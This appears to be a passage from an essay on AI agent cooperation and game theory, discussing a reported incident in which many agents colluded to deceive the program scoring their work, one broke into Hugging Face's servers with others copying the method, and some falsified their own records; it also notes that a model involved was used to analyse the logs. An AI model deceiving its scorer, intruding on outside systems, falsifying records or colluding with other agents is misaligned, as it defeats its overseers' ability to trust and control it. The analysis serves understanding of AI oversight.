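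The agents mostly wanted to deceive the program that scored their work, because many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake. They divided the work, and one agent gave out around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They developed conventions for telling each other to wait or stop, but these sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances to get information for the rest. Duclaux and colleagues cite the incident as a puzzle for game theory, which predicts that a rational player will not choose an action that leaves it worse off whatever the others do.

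Wijk and colleagues describe agents that cooperated through messages and shared files, with no sign that they examined each other's weights. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, a second repeated the method and posted the result, and hundreds of others then joined in. Agents can evidently coordinate on a large scale without proofs about each other's code.

However, these agents were not rivals in the realist sense. A general method of cheating would have helped all of them, so most of their cooperation didn't require anyone to give up an advantage. The sacrifices they did make were often small. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one agent that it had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, but an agent that expects to fail whatever it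 does loses almost nothing by cooperating.

The agents also came from a small number of models by one developer, and many were presumably running the same weights. This may have helped them cooperate, since players in the work of Oesterheld and colleagues could cooperate based on their similarity alone. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". We can't tell from the incident whether this came from shared weights, the shared task or something in their training, or whether an American and a Chinese military system with opposed instructions would cooperate in the same way.

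The Hugging Face incident is a clear case in which only one side could read the other. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning, but the agents could not see how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers. They didn't rely on it because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting around a check that OpenAI had not set up.

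The investigators' view was also imperfect. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of what the record showed, although the tests the investigators noticed were small. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. As Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out, this was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. Using another developer's model to read the records would be safer if the agents cooperated because they were so alike, but it would be much less of a safeguard if they needed only a common interest and a way to send messages.
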